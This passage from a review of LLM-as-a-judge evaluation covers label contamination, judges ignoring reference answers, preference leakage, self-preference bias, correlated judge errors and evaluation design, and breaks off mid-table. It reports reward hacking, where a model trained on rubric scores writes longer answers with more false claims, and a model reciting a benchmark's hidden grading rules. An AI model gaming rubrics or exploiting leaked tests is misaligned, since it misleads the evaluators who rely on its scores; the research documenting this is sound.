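| Asks for separate scores on topicality and trustworthiness first | +0.21 |
| Asks the model to simulate several raters | −0.13 |

The narrative made little difference, although it states what the assessors counted as relevant. Adding it left kappa practically unchanged when none of the other features were switched on (0.38 without it and 0.37 with it). Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's background knowledge, "especially on public data like this", may have been enough. That could be knowledge of what people usually want to know about the Hubble telescope, or of the narrative itself. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the 2004 narratives had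 been public for almost two decades.

The first feature in the table was meant to draw on a guideline the model had already learned. The researchers put "search quality rater", a phrase from Google's manual, in the prompt as shorthand for the manual and the public discussion of it. Kappa fell slightly. If the phrase did make the model apply Google's standard, this would make sense, because TREC's assessors followed a different one. They were to imagine writing a report on the topic and ask whether they would use anything from the document. But nobody tested whether the phrase had this effect, and a role description could also lower agreement for other reasons.

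In early tests by Thomas and colleagues, GPT-4 couldn't reproduce TREC documents or relevance labels with better than chance accuracy. They give no details of these tests, and failing to reproduce data is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it.

The large effect of the prompt is some evidence that the judge was not mainly reciting memorised labels. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the 32 prompts, and from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 paraphrases of the best one. Recited labels would probably depend less on how the prompt explained the task, although wording can also affect what a model recalls.

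Bing's own data provide better evidence. Microsoft collected the reference labels internally, from the people who had made the searches, so GPT-4 had probably not trained on them. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 19% for the best crowd workers and 24% for Microsoft's own staff. GPT-4 could evidently judge relevance well without having memorised the labels, though memory may still have raised its agreement on the TREC collection.

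### Topics that were new in July 2024

The retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC 2024, in which systems find passages and use them to write answers, allowed a cleaner test. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, objected that Thomas and colleagues had tried a modern method on a 20-year-old collection whose public labels might have been in the training data. They planned their own comparison in advance:

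1. Take new queries from Bing's logs and release them as topics only a few weeks before the deadline in the summer of 2024.
2. Collect results from the participating search systems. There were 301 topics and 77 runs (sets of results), from 19 teams.
3. Have GPT-4o judge the pooled passages with a prompt modelled on the best one from Thomas and colleagues.
4. Have NIST's assessors label the passages for 27 of the topics without seeing the model's labels.
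5. Rank the 77 runs by each set of labels and compare the rankings.

GPT-4o couldn't have memorised the human labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. The passages came from the web, though, and were probably in its training data.

The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For a common measure of the first 20 results, tau was 0.890, so roughly 5.5% of pairs of runs changed order between the two sets of labels. For two measures that covered the first 100 results, tau was 0.944 and 0.929. Agreement was much lower on single topics, with average taus of 0.553 for the first 20 results and 0.767 and 0.829 for the first 100. Many errors in individual judgments cancelled out when the researchers averaged over topics.

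GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors. Of an average of 332 passages per topic, the assessors judged 172 irrelevant, while GPT-4o judged only 108 irrelevant. Most of the judges tested on another new collection, *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset from August 2026, were lenient too. They agreed with unanimous human raters more often on relevant documents than on irrelevant ones. Memorised labels can't explain this leniency, because the judges are departing from the human labels.

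The 2024 result shows that a judge can reproduce a ranking of search systems without having seen the labels. It doesn't show that the judge learned the standard from its prompt, because the definitions of the four grades matched those of earlier Deep Learning tracks. It also doesn't measure how much memorised labels inflate results on older collections, since the experiment included no comparable old collection.

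New test items also stay unseen only until later models train on them. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) introduced a set of search queries that were absent from models' training data until May 2025, to test models that reorder search results. Models with later training cutoffs may have trained on those queries. Current judges may also have trained on the TREC 2024 labels, so repeating the 2024 comparison with one of them would no longer rule out contamination.

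### What training on earlier labels does

A judge trained on older labels from the same series may agree better with new ones without having memorised any of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model-made labels for part of the 2023 Deep Learning collection. Some teams had fine-tuned their judges on labels from previous years. One of these judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the 2019–2022 labels, reached a kappa of 0.282 on the four-grade scale, second only to GPT-4o at 0.286. Most of the 8-billion-parameter judges without fine-tuning scored around 0.2.

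But another team's Llama 3 judge, trained on the 2019–2021 labels, scored only 0.176, though its ranking of search systems was the closest to the human one, with a tau of 0.952. The teams used different prompts and training methods, so these results don't isolate the effect of the old labels. If the old labels did help, the judge learned something about how TREC's assessors grade, which is useful to an evaluator who wants TREC's standard.

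Judges may have had higher kappas on older collections than on the 2023 labels because they remembered the older collections. One participant said it was hard to get above 0.3 on the 2023 labels, although earlier papers reported 0.4 to 0.6, and suspected that the data were harder or noisier. The grading scale explains part of the gap. When Rahmani and colleagues merged the three upper grades into one, the best judge's kappa rose from 0.286 to 0.416, and Thomas and colleagues had reported only two-grade figures. The rest could come from memorised labels, the documents, the sampling or the human raters.

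### A risk that nobody has audited

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models as judges on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, whose labels had been public for years. On the four-grade scale, the judges rated between 45% and 67% of the passages higher than the human assessors did, and between 5% and 12% lower. Kappa between the judges and the assessors was between 0.09 and 0.24. These models can't have recited more than a small share of the labels, or they would have agreed with the humans far more often.

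Yu and colleagues warn that memorised labels could make a judge look better than it is. Their experiments partly address this risk. In one, they had another model shorten or expand the passages while keeping the meaning, so the judges had probably not seen the exact texts. Shorter versions got lower grades. In another, they put the query at the start of irrelevant passages, and one judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave most of these passages the top grade. Memorised labels for particular passages can't explain errors on altered passages. The researchers add that the judges might still have picked up general habits from the original collection, and they leave a rigorous contamination audit to future work.

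As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an audit for relevance labels. The closest is Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit, which tested the essays but not their scores.

To check whether a judge has memorised TREC labels, an auditor could give it a topic number and a document identifier, without any text, and ask for the grade. The judge would have to do better than always picking the most common grade. Even then, it might not have memorised the labels, because identifiers may contain clues, such as the newspaper a document came from. Dietz and colleagues warn that models can often guess hidden evaluation data when it follows an obvious pattern. The auditor should therefore run the same test on labels from after the judge's training cutoff. Success on only the old labels would suggest memorisation. To find out whether memory affects the verdicts, the auditor would then have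 to compare how often the judge agrees with labels it can recall and with equally difficult ones it can't.

### Contamination of the benchmarks for judges

Researchers also test judges on public benchmarks of preferences between chatbot answers, such as RewardBench. Each RewardBench item consists of a user's prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The benchmark was designed for reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to improve chatbots, but researchers also use it to test prompted judges such as GPT-4o.

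*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a case of contamination. The paper's two reward models were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench when the benchmark's maintainers reported that about 5,000 prompts in the models' training data might overlap with it. Most of the overlap came from a dataset written by Llama 3.1 405B. Developers make such a dataset by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, after which it writes a plausible user request. The maintainers suspected that Llama had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

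The maintainers' script looked for shared sequences of more than seven words. The table gives its results for three datasets and for a cleaned version of the Skywork data.

| Training dataset | Overlapping prompts in the dataset | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

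Many of the open reward models on the leaderboard had been trained on datasets like these. Yet when Liu and colleagues retrained their own models on the cleaned data, their scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one.

The overlap was in the prompts, which may be why it didn't inflate the scores. In the dataset responsible for most of the overlap, the Llama model had written new answers, and another reward model had selected the better one. The training data therefore contained benchmark questions without the benchmark's answers and labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, in which case training on them would have lowered the scores. Differences of about half a point could also be due to chance.

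Other preference and chat datasets also overlap with benchmarks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two examples. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, shares prompts with the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, shares prompts with safety evaluations. UltraFeedback is also part of Preference 700K. A search for matching prompts can't show whether a judge has memorised the human verdicts, because the judge could only have memorised them if its training data also contained the answers and the preference between them. This might happen if someone uploaded a whole benchmark file.

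### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

When a grading prompt includes the reference answer to a factual question, the judge only has to check whether the tested model's answer matches it. But the judge may have learned an answer during training, from the benchmark itself or from other text, and may grade against that answer instead of the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by changing the reference. For each question, they prepared the original reference, a false reference, and a full-sentence answer matching each. For example, if the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false one might be Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge graded both answers against both references, with instructions to go by the reference provided.

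A judge that followed the reference would score 100% whether the reference was the original or a false one. A judge that ignored it and relied on true knowledge would score 100% with the original and 0% with the false one. With the false reference, a judge that rejected both answers would score 50%.

The researchers tested 13 judges on four public question sets. The table shows the accuracy of six of the judges on SciQ, which covers school science, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about who did something. The false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

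| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, false | PopQA, original | PopQA, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by almost half. The drop was largest for answers that matched the false reference, which means judges often rejected answers that agreed with the reference they were given. Two of the models scored well below 50% on SciQ, so they must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference.

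More plausible false references lowered judges' accuracy less. When GPT-5 wrote these references, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Judges also followed false references more readily on questions about facts that change quickly, which they presumably knew less firmly. False references that named famous people caused more errors than those that named obscure people.

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on what they already know, but one of their controls complicates this. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. Accuracy was almost the same with both references, which shows that the judges could do the grading task. But the judges also followed the original reference when it contradicted their own answers, so disagreement alone is not enough to cause the problem.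 Judges seem to reject a reference when they are confident that it is wrong, or when it makes no sense as an answer to the question.

Changing the prompt helped only in some cases. On SciQ with random references, the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracies was 48.7 percentage points. A firmer instruction reduced it to 34.1, worked examples barely changed it (49.2), and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. On PopQA with plausible references, however, step-by-step reasoning cut the gap from 10.9 points to 2.3. The researchers think that reasoning gives a judge more chance to use its own knowledge when the reference is obviously false.

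Models trained to reason did much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any question set, and turning on reasoning greatly reduced Qwen3 30B's losses. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when it graded against a contradictory reference. The paper warns that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2's performance declined steeply when the paper tested it on conflicting information. Those tests were general, though, so GPT-5's near-perfect grading is more direct evidence.

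These experiments can't show where the judges' knowledge came from. SciQ is public, so a judge could have memorised its answers, but it could equally have learned that water boils at 100 °C from thousands of other pages. Either source has the same effect on an evaluation. If a benchmark's maintainers correct a wrong answer, a judge that is confident of the old one may mark models down for giving the new one. If the answer key contains an error, a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead could be more accurate than the key, although its measured agreement with the key would fall.

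## What happens when the judge and the tested model learned from the same material?

Tested models learn from the same web text as their judges, and many also train on text that a judge or a related model wrote. This can affect scores in three ways. A tested model may learn a published rubric and write its answers to fit it. It may also train on a judge's output and pick up features that the judge scores highly. And when several judges grade together, they may give the same wrong verdict because their training data overlap.

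### Tested models that write to a public rubric

HealthBench is a public benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, each with a physician's rubric that gives points for what a good answer contains and deducts points for what it should avoid. Researchers now use these rubrics to train models as well as to test them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used 2,000 conversations and their rubrics for training and 2,500 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) and *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained on material from the easier conversations and tested on the 1,000 hardest. *Rubricon* (2026) also used HealthBench in its training experiments.

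These studies report the training openly, and the first three describe keeping the test conversations separate. But what a model learns from one rubric can help it with another. *InfiMed-ORBIT* found very few test conversations that closely matched its training material in both prompt and rubric. It still describes its results as generalisation to new prompts "within a common rubric framework", because the rubrics come from shared templates. A HealthBench score can't show whether the model learned medicine or only what HealthBench gives points for.

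Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far judgments made with a rubric can diverge from those made without it. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions, each with its own rubric, and rewarded each answer according to the number of rubric points a grading model gave it. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers to new questions with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when the prompt included the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

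The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving content out. The trained model's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. These rubrics came from an automated collection, not from HealthBench, whose rubrics are less lopsided at 76% and 23%. No people compared the answers, so the judges without the rubric may have been applying their own preferences.

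Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to measure how far a model has absorbed a rubric. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then computed how probable it found the same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average over answers of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token

A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. During training, the gap's correlation with the score from the three leading models was between 0.91 and 0.97. Anyone could compute the gap for an open model and a public rubric, but they would need to compare it with the gap for a model that predates the rubric.

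None of these studies shows a commercial model learning a rubric from the web. The closest measured case concerns hidden tests on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do tasks on a computer and programs check the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker in which the model Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old rule, much as some judges keep applying an old guideline.

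Qin and colleagues repeated the audit and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 for its predecessor. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. A model judge counted these cases, so the totals may include mistakes, but four exact ranges would be hard to guess. A tested model can evidently retain the rules a benchmark uses to grade it. It is still unknown whether models also retain rubrics written in ordinary prose.

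### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a tested model that learned from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use that name for inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. They distinguish three relationships:

- The judge and the writer of the data are the same model.
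- One inherited from the other, through further training of the same model or training on its outputs.
- Both belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT.

The main experiment tested the closest relationship:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. Li and colleagues trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction tuning, to avoid the influence of other models' writing.
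3. These "students" answered the questions of two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. The three original models judged the students' answers in pairs.

Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For two models i and j,

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

score = ½ · [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 62% of comparisons and the other's in 38%. Each student's average across the two judges is 50%, so the score is (62 − 50)/50 = 24%. If one student is better, it wins more often with both judges, and most of that advantage cancels out. The table gives the scores in percent, averaged over the two benchmarks.

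| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The effect nearly disappears for GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score only detects differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama reward the same features, each will favour the other's student as much as its own. That would fit the table, where both high scores involve Gemini.

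Li and colleagues tested the looser relationships with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students. When a student wrote the training data for a second student, the original judges still favoured the second student descended from them, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% depending on the prompts. When the judge was a close relative of the model that wrote the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, the score fell to 8.9%. With more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%.

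The bias also depended on how the students were trained. The 23.6% score came from training them to imitate answers. The score was 5.2% when they learned from the big models' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they were given four example answers in the prompt without any training. When Li and colleagues diluted the synthetic answers with other data, the bias shrank in proportion, with no threshold below which it vanished. It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

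The judges seem to respond to style without recognising their students. They did no better than chance when asked whether one of their students had written an answer, while a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

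The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues class three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. These models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to show that leakage caused the difference.

### Do judges favour familiar text?

A judge might favour answers from models trained on its output because they resemble what it would write itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" for judges favouring their own answers, but had too little data to tell whether the bias existed. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred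 its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

A fair judge could also show a difference like this. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so the remaining pairs probably include many close calls and human mistakes, where even a fair judge would often disagree with the human choice.

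Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether familiarity explained the preference. They used open models as judges and measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. This tendency was roughly as strong when another model had written the answer, so authorship seemed to matter less than familiarity. The explanation remains untested for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

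Later work suggests that familiarity only partly explains a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. A judge still favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Familiar text may also be better. In the 2024 rubric experiment, perplexity tracked human ratings of writing quality quite well. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favour their own answers more, mostly because those answers are correct. This is a good defence of judges on such tasks, but it has little bearing on writing, where correctness can't justify a preference and where preference leakage was larger.

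*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models as medical judges, avoids much of this problem by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. If the answer were better, the outside judges should rank it highly too. The judges still favoured their own answers, and they favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, so it probably wasn't due to answers matching the rubric.

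If familiarity raises scores, a tested model that repeats passages from the judge's training data should score higher, even if they don't suit the question. None of these experiments tested this by planting such passages.

### Why three judges can count for fewer than three

Evaluators often combine several judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. Suppose three judges grade 100 book reviews under the latest edition of the invented library manual, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 10 reviews (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104).

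Now suppose all three judges learned an older edition, which leads them to the same wrong verdict on the same 10 reviews. Each judge's other 10 errors fall at random among the remaining 90. The majority is then wrong on about 13 reviews. Unanimous verdicts are affected much more, with about 14% of them wrong, compared with 1.5% if the errors were independent.

A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors,

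n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.44, so the average verdict of the three judges is as uncertain as that of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach about 98%. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, since leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for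 three Gemini models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and in about half of these errors they labelled a pair as a contradiction when people didn't. These errors look more like the result of a shared idea of contradiction than nine separate mistakes. Human raters weren't fully independent either, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets.

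Errors in the human labels can exaggerate the correlation between judges' errors, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 4% of the RewardBench labels were wrong, three judges with an apparent accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed their estimate for ten other judges (five small models with two prompts each). But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would matter much less.

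*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, from April 2026, tries to separate shared errors from the effect of hard questions. For models i and j answering T questions, it computes

BEI = (1/T) · Σ a_t · (Y_it · Y_jt − p_it · p_jt)

Y_it is 1 if model i gets question t wrong and 0 otherwise, and p_it is the model's expected failure rate on questions of that difficulty. The weight a_t is the share of the other models that got the question right, so joint failures on easy questions count most. A second measure, CIG, is how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusted for how often other models choose that option.

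The researchers computed BEI and CIG for 18 models on biology and psychology questions. Three of the models then judged answers to law and business questions. A judge's approval tended to be less reliable for models that shared more of its errors, with rank correlations of 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

These correlations may partly reflect how good the tested models are. The study measured the share of approved answers that were correct, and that share is lower for a weak model even if the judge treats all models alike. If a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 96% of the answers it approves will be correct for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 75% for a model with 50% accuracy. Correcting for the judges' shared errors also brought little benefit. Weighting the three judges by accuracy raised the accuracy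 of their combined verdict from 84.7% to 88.1%, and adding the correction raised it only to 88.2%.

Nobody has shown that overlapping training data cause these correlations. In a small test, Hossain and colleagues ruled out preference training as the cause, because training six judges on preferences slightly lowered their correlation, from 0.174 to 0.153. Similar ability, similar tuning and ambiguous items remain possible causes.

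### Can a judge grade a system as good as itself?

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that model judges have a more basic problem when they are used to evaluate search. A search system and a judge both predict which documents are relevant, so if the judge were the best predictor, people would use it as the search system. If the judge's predictions become the answer key, no system can score higher than the judge. A system that finds a relevant document the judge missed loses points for it, so a new model that is better than the judge may score lower than an old one.

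Systems end up in the wrong order when they share the judge's mistakes to different degrees, not because of the ceiling alone. Suppose a judge labels 80% of documents correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the systems, a perfect system agrees with it on 80% of documents, and a system that is right 90% of the time agrees on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so the better system still ranks higher. But a copy of the judge, which is right only 80% of the time, scores 100% and ranks above both.

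In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz (2026) describes how a field can drift into this situation. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people about the current systems. Developers then build the judge's signal into their systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Human assessors find that this improves the systems, but the judge now grades systems that imitate it, so the earlier check no longer applies. In the extreme case, if evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword search method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

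One reply is that the judge can be larger and slower than the systems it grades. A model that takes seconds to read each passage may be fast enough for an evaluation but too slow for a search engine. Soboroff accepts that cost was a barrier in 2024 but expects better hardware and smaller models to remove it. Developers can also avoid the cost of running the judge by training a small, fast system on its output, but the judge may then favour that system, a bias called preference leakage.

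A stronger reply is that the judge can have information that the systems lack, such as a reference answer or human labels for the same topics. Soboroff makes this exception himself, but warns against assuming that a judge gained such an advantage from its training data. Even a judge that had memorised TREC's relevance labels might have no advantage, since the search systems could have trained on them too. Dietz objects that developers can also build anything in the evaluator into their systems, except fresh human judgment. A reference answer kept private until the systems have submitted their results also avoids this problem, at least for one round, but a published rubric doesn't.

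## How should an evaluation with a model judge be designed and reported?

A judge's prior does most harm to organisations whose rules differ from the usual ones on only a few points, because a judge that ignores those points still gets most items right. Suppose a charity for people recovering from eating disorders wants to offer them a chatbot and is choosing between two, Alder and Birch. A model judge will grade thousands of replies against the charity's content policy, and the charity will publish the share of each chatbot's replies that break it. (The charity and all its numbers are an invention.)

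Three of the charity's rules are unusual. Replies may not contain calorie counts, even correct ones. They also may not praise weight loss, which a typical policy would allow as harmless encouragement. But they may openly discuss a user's past self-harm, where a typical policy would require more caution.

### Choosing a judge

A short program can check the calorie rule in place of a model judge by finding numbers followed by "calories" or "kcal". Unlike a model judge, the program has no prior. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to weigh model judges against rule-based programs. The other two rules require some understanding of the text. For those rules, the charity's policy and a typical one lead to different verdicts on 15% of replies.

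Model judges are attractive for such rules because they save time and money. The research organisation RAND found that a model with a single rubric was in several cases at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, and used less than a thousandth of the time and money. The single rubric also beat more complex set-ups that graded each criterion separately or optimised the prompt automatically, so the charity can start with one plain prompt.

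Evaluators should still expect a model judge to make mistakes, even with a detailed rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on research reports and code, and found considerable noise in how they checked detailed rubrics. Majority voting helped, but with diminishing returns.

The charity rules out judges related to Alder or Birch because of preference leakage. If it serves people in several languages, it needs human labels in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust judges too much in multilingual settings and usually relied on a single judge. The charity ends up with two candidates, judge X and judge Y.

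### New items, kept private

To rule out memorised labels, the charity collects questions from its users after both judges' training cutoffs, gets new replies from Alder and Birch, and has its staff label the replies. TREC used the same approach in 2024. The charity has to get consent, remove personal details and pay for the labelling. The items also stop being new once later models train on them.

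New items don't remove the judge's prior, though. Even if the charity wrote its policy last month, the judge may have learned years ago that praising weight loss is kind.

The items stay useful for longer if the charity keeps them private. It sends them to the judge through an API, under a contract that forbids training on them, and nobody pastes them into a public chat window. Secrecy can still fail, as it did when Kimi K3.1 recited hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench.

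### Neutral label names

Words like "safe" and "unsafe" can lead a judge to apply a familiar standard instead of the one it was given. The charity can instead define "category 1" and "category 2" directly and ask the judge to choose between them. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment with altered safety policies, neutral labels like these helped far more under one policy than under the other.

Neutral names can also make the model perform worse. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, replaced all the category names in two social-science codebooks with codes such as "L001". The model then did worse on the category "Other" in one codebook, while scores hardly changed in the second. Trying both versions takes only one extra run, so the charity can keep whichever does better in the adherence test. If it uses neutral names, it needs to remove the old names from the whole prompt, including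 the examples.

### How many items an adherence test needs

The adherence test covers replies on which the two policies give opposite verdicts, since only these show which standard the judge applies. For a share p measured on n items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error for a proportion p is largest when p is 0.5. With 100 items, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percentage points.

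If 15% of replies separate the policies, the charity needs about 100 / 0.15 ≈ 667 random replies to find 100 useful ones. Two members of staff who each spend 90 seconds on every reply would need 33 hours between them. Searching for replies that mention weight, body size or self-harm is quicker. If half of the replies found this way separate the policies, 200 are enough, and the labelling takes 10 hours. Staff could also write suitable replies themselves, but these may be more obvious than the ones real chatbots produce.

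The charity shouldn't use the judge itself to find these items. If it ran the judge under both policies and kept only the replies whose verdict changed, it would discard the cases where the judge had ignored the new rule.

A set of selected items can't show how the judge does on ordinary replies, so the charity also labels a random sample. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, recommend a similar mixture of random and difficult cases for a pilot study. Suppose the results are as follows:

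| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the policies agree (85% of replies) | 98% | 92% |
| Correct where they differ (15% of replies) | 50% | 88% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 91% |

Judges X and Y would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. On the items where the policies differ, X scores 50% (±10 points) and Y scores 88% (±6 points). The charity chooses Y, although Y makes more mistakes on ordinary replies. The charity should also report results for the praise rule and the self-harm rule separately, because a judge might follow one and ignore the other. With 50 items for each rule, the margin of error for each score is up to 14 points.

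If the charity tries several prompts, it needs separate items for tuning and for the final test, or it will pick the prompt that happens to suit the test. The International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation as a starting point, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A final test on only 20 to 30 of the charity's 100 items would have a margin of 18 to 22 points, so the charity should keep all 100 for the final test and label more items for tuning.

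### Is the judge, the guideline or the human label at fault?

Judge Y disagrees with the staff on 12 of the 100 items. The disagreements don't all show that Y ignored the policy, because the policy may be unclear or the staff may have made a mistake. Tai and Li describe an audit that separates these causes:

1. Run the model on labelled texts and find the categories where it does worst.
2. See which categories it confuses.
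3. For each common confusion, read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the written rules, and decide what caused the disagreement.
4. Rewrite a rule only if most of these texts reveal the same fault in it.
5. Test the new wording on texts that played no part in the first four steps.

The table shows the four possible findings in step 3, with invented counts for judge Y.

| What the reviewer finds | Cause | What to do | Items |
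|---|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the human label | The judge's error | Change the prompt or the judge | 5 |
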